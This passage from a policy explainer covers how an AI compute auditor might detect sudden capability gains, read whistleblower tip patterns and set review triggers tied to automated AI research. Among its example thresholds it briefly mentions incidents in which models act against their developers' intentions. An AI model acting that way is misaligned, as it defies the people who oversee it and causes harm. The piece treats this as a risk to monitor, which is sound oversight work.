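If most developers' models become stronger than expected at the same time, the likely cause is better methods, and the auditor should lower the threshold instead of investigating anyone. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon their scale could detect a doubling in the speed of progress. Detection took two to three months under realistic conditions, but the test also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Requiring a second, independent test with the same error rate to agree would cut false alarms to about 14%. On real data, IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest a steeper trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

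**Tips that come only from outside the audited firms.** Suppose twelve people report possible violations in a year, and none of them works for an audited firm, although those firms employ half the people in the field. If tips were equally likely from both groups, the chance of this would be about one in 4,000. Perhaps the audits work and violations have moved elsewhere, in which case the auditor should move effort to where the tips point. But employees of the audited firms may instead be afraid to talk.

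The auditor can test whether the reporting channel works by looking at less serious complaints. If employees of audited firms report minor safety problems but no undeclared runs, the channel probably works. If they report nothing, the auditor should spend money on confidential interviews and protection for informants before it moves inspectors away. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would strengthen that protection.

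Outside information can also point to known chips. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips rented through cloud services in Thailand. If that is right, checks on cloud customers might have found the run, but searching China for a hidden data centre would not have.

### Triggers other than compute

Such signs appear after something has changed. Governments could also agree in advance on events that would prompt a review, and some of the most useful are unrelated to FLOP.

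IFP proposes thresholds for the automation of AI research itself. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, write guidelines that say how much risk from automated research is unacceptable. Crossing a threshold would lead the government and companies to consider moving people and chips from automated research to safety work, to defences against misuse, and to wider use of existing models. IFP proposes no figures, but it gives examples of what a threshold could measure:

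- how quickly a company's models improve from one version to the next
- whether an AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method such as RSA or AES
- whether an AI system can help produce a biological weapon with a small investment in ordinary equipment
- how much harm results from incidents in which models act against their developers' intentions

More automation of research could make an auditor's other thresholds go out of date faster. If it doubled the pace of progress in methods, a compute requirement that now falls 3× a year would fall 9× a year. The auditor could therefore agree to review its thresholds monthly instead of quarterly once automation passed a certain level.

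Measuring that level is difficult. IFP suggests that companies publish how much compute they use for AI-designed and human-designed experiments, how often people review the AI's work, and how their research staff is changing. But it recommends against legally requiring them to, so an auditor would depend on what each company chose to release and how it counted. An embedded evaluator could check the figures, but only at companies that admit one. A secret project would report nothing, so these triggers can't replace the search for hidden chips.

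It is also unclear how much automation will speed up progress. IFP accepts that even full automation might only sustain the present trend. Epoch AI points out that if improvements in methods work best in large runs, a shortage of compute could hold back automated researchers too.

Early triggers are therefore ambiguous. Clearer ones, such as an AI system breaking a major encryption method, appear only after the dangerous model exists. An auditor could respond to a rise in automated research or an unexpected jump in test scores by moving inspectors or shortening the time between reviews, because a mistake there would do little harm. Stopping a company's training runs would require stronger evidence, such as a failed safety test or a confirmed violation.
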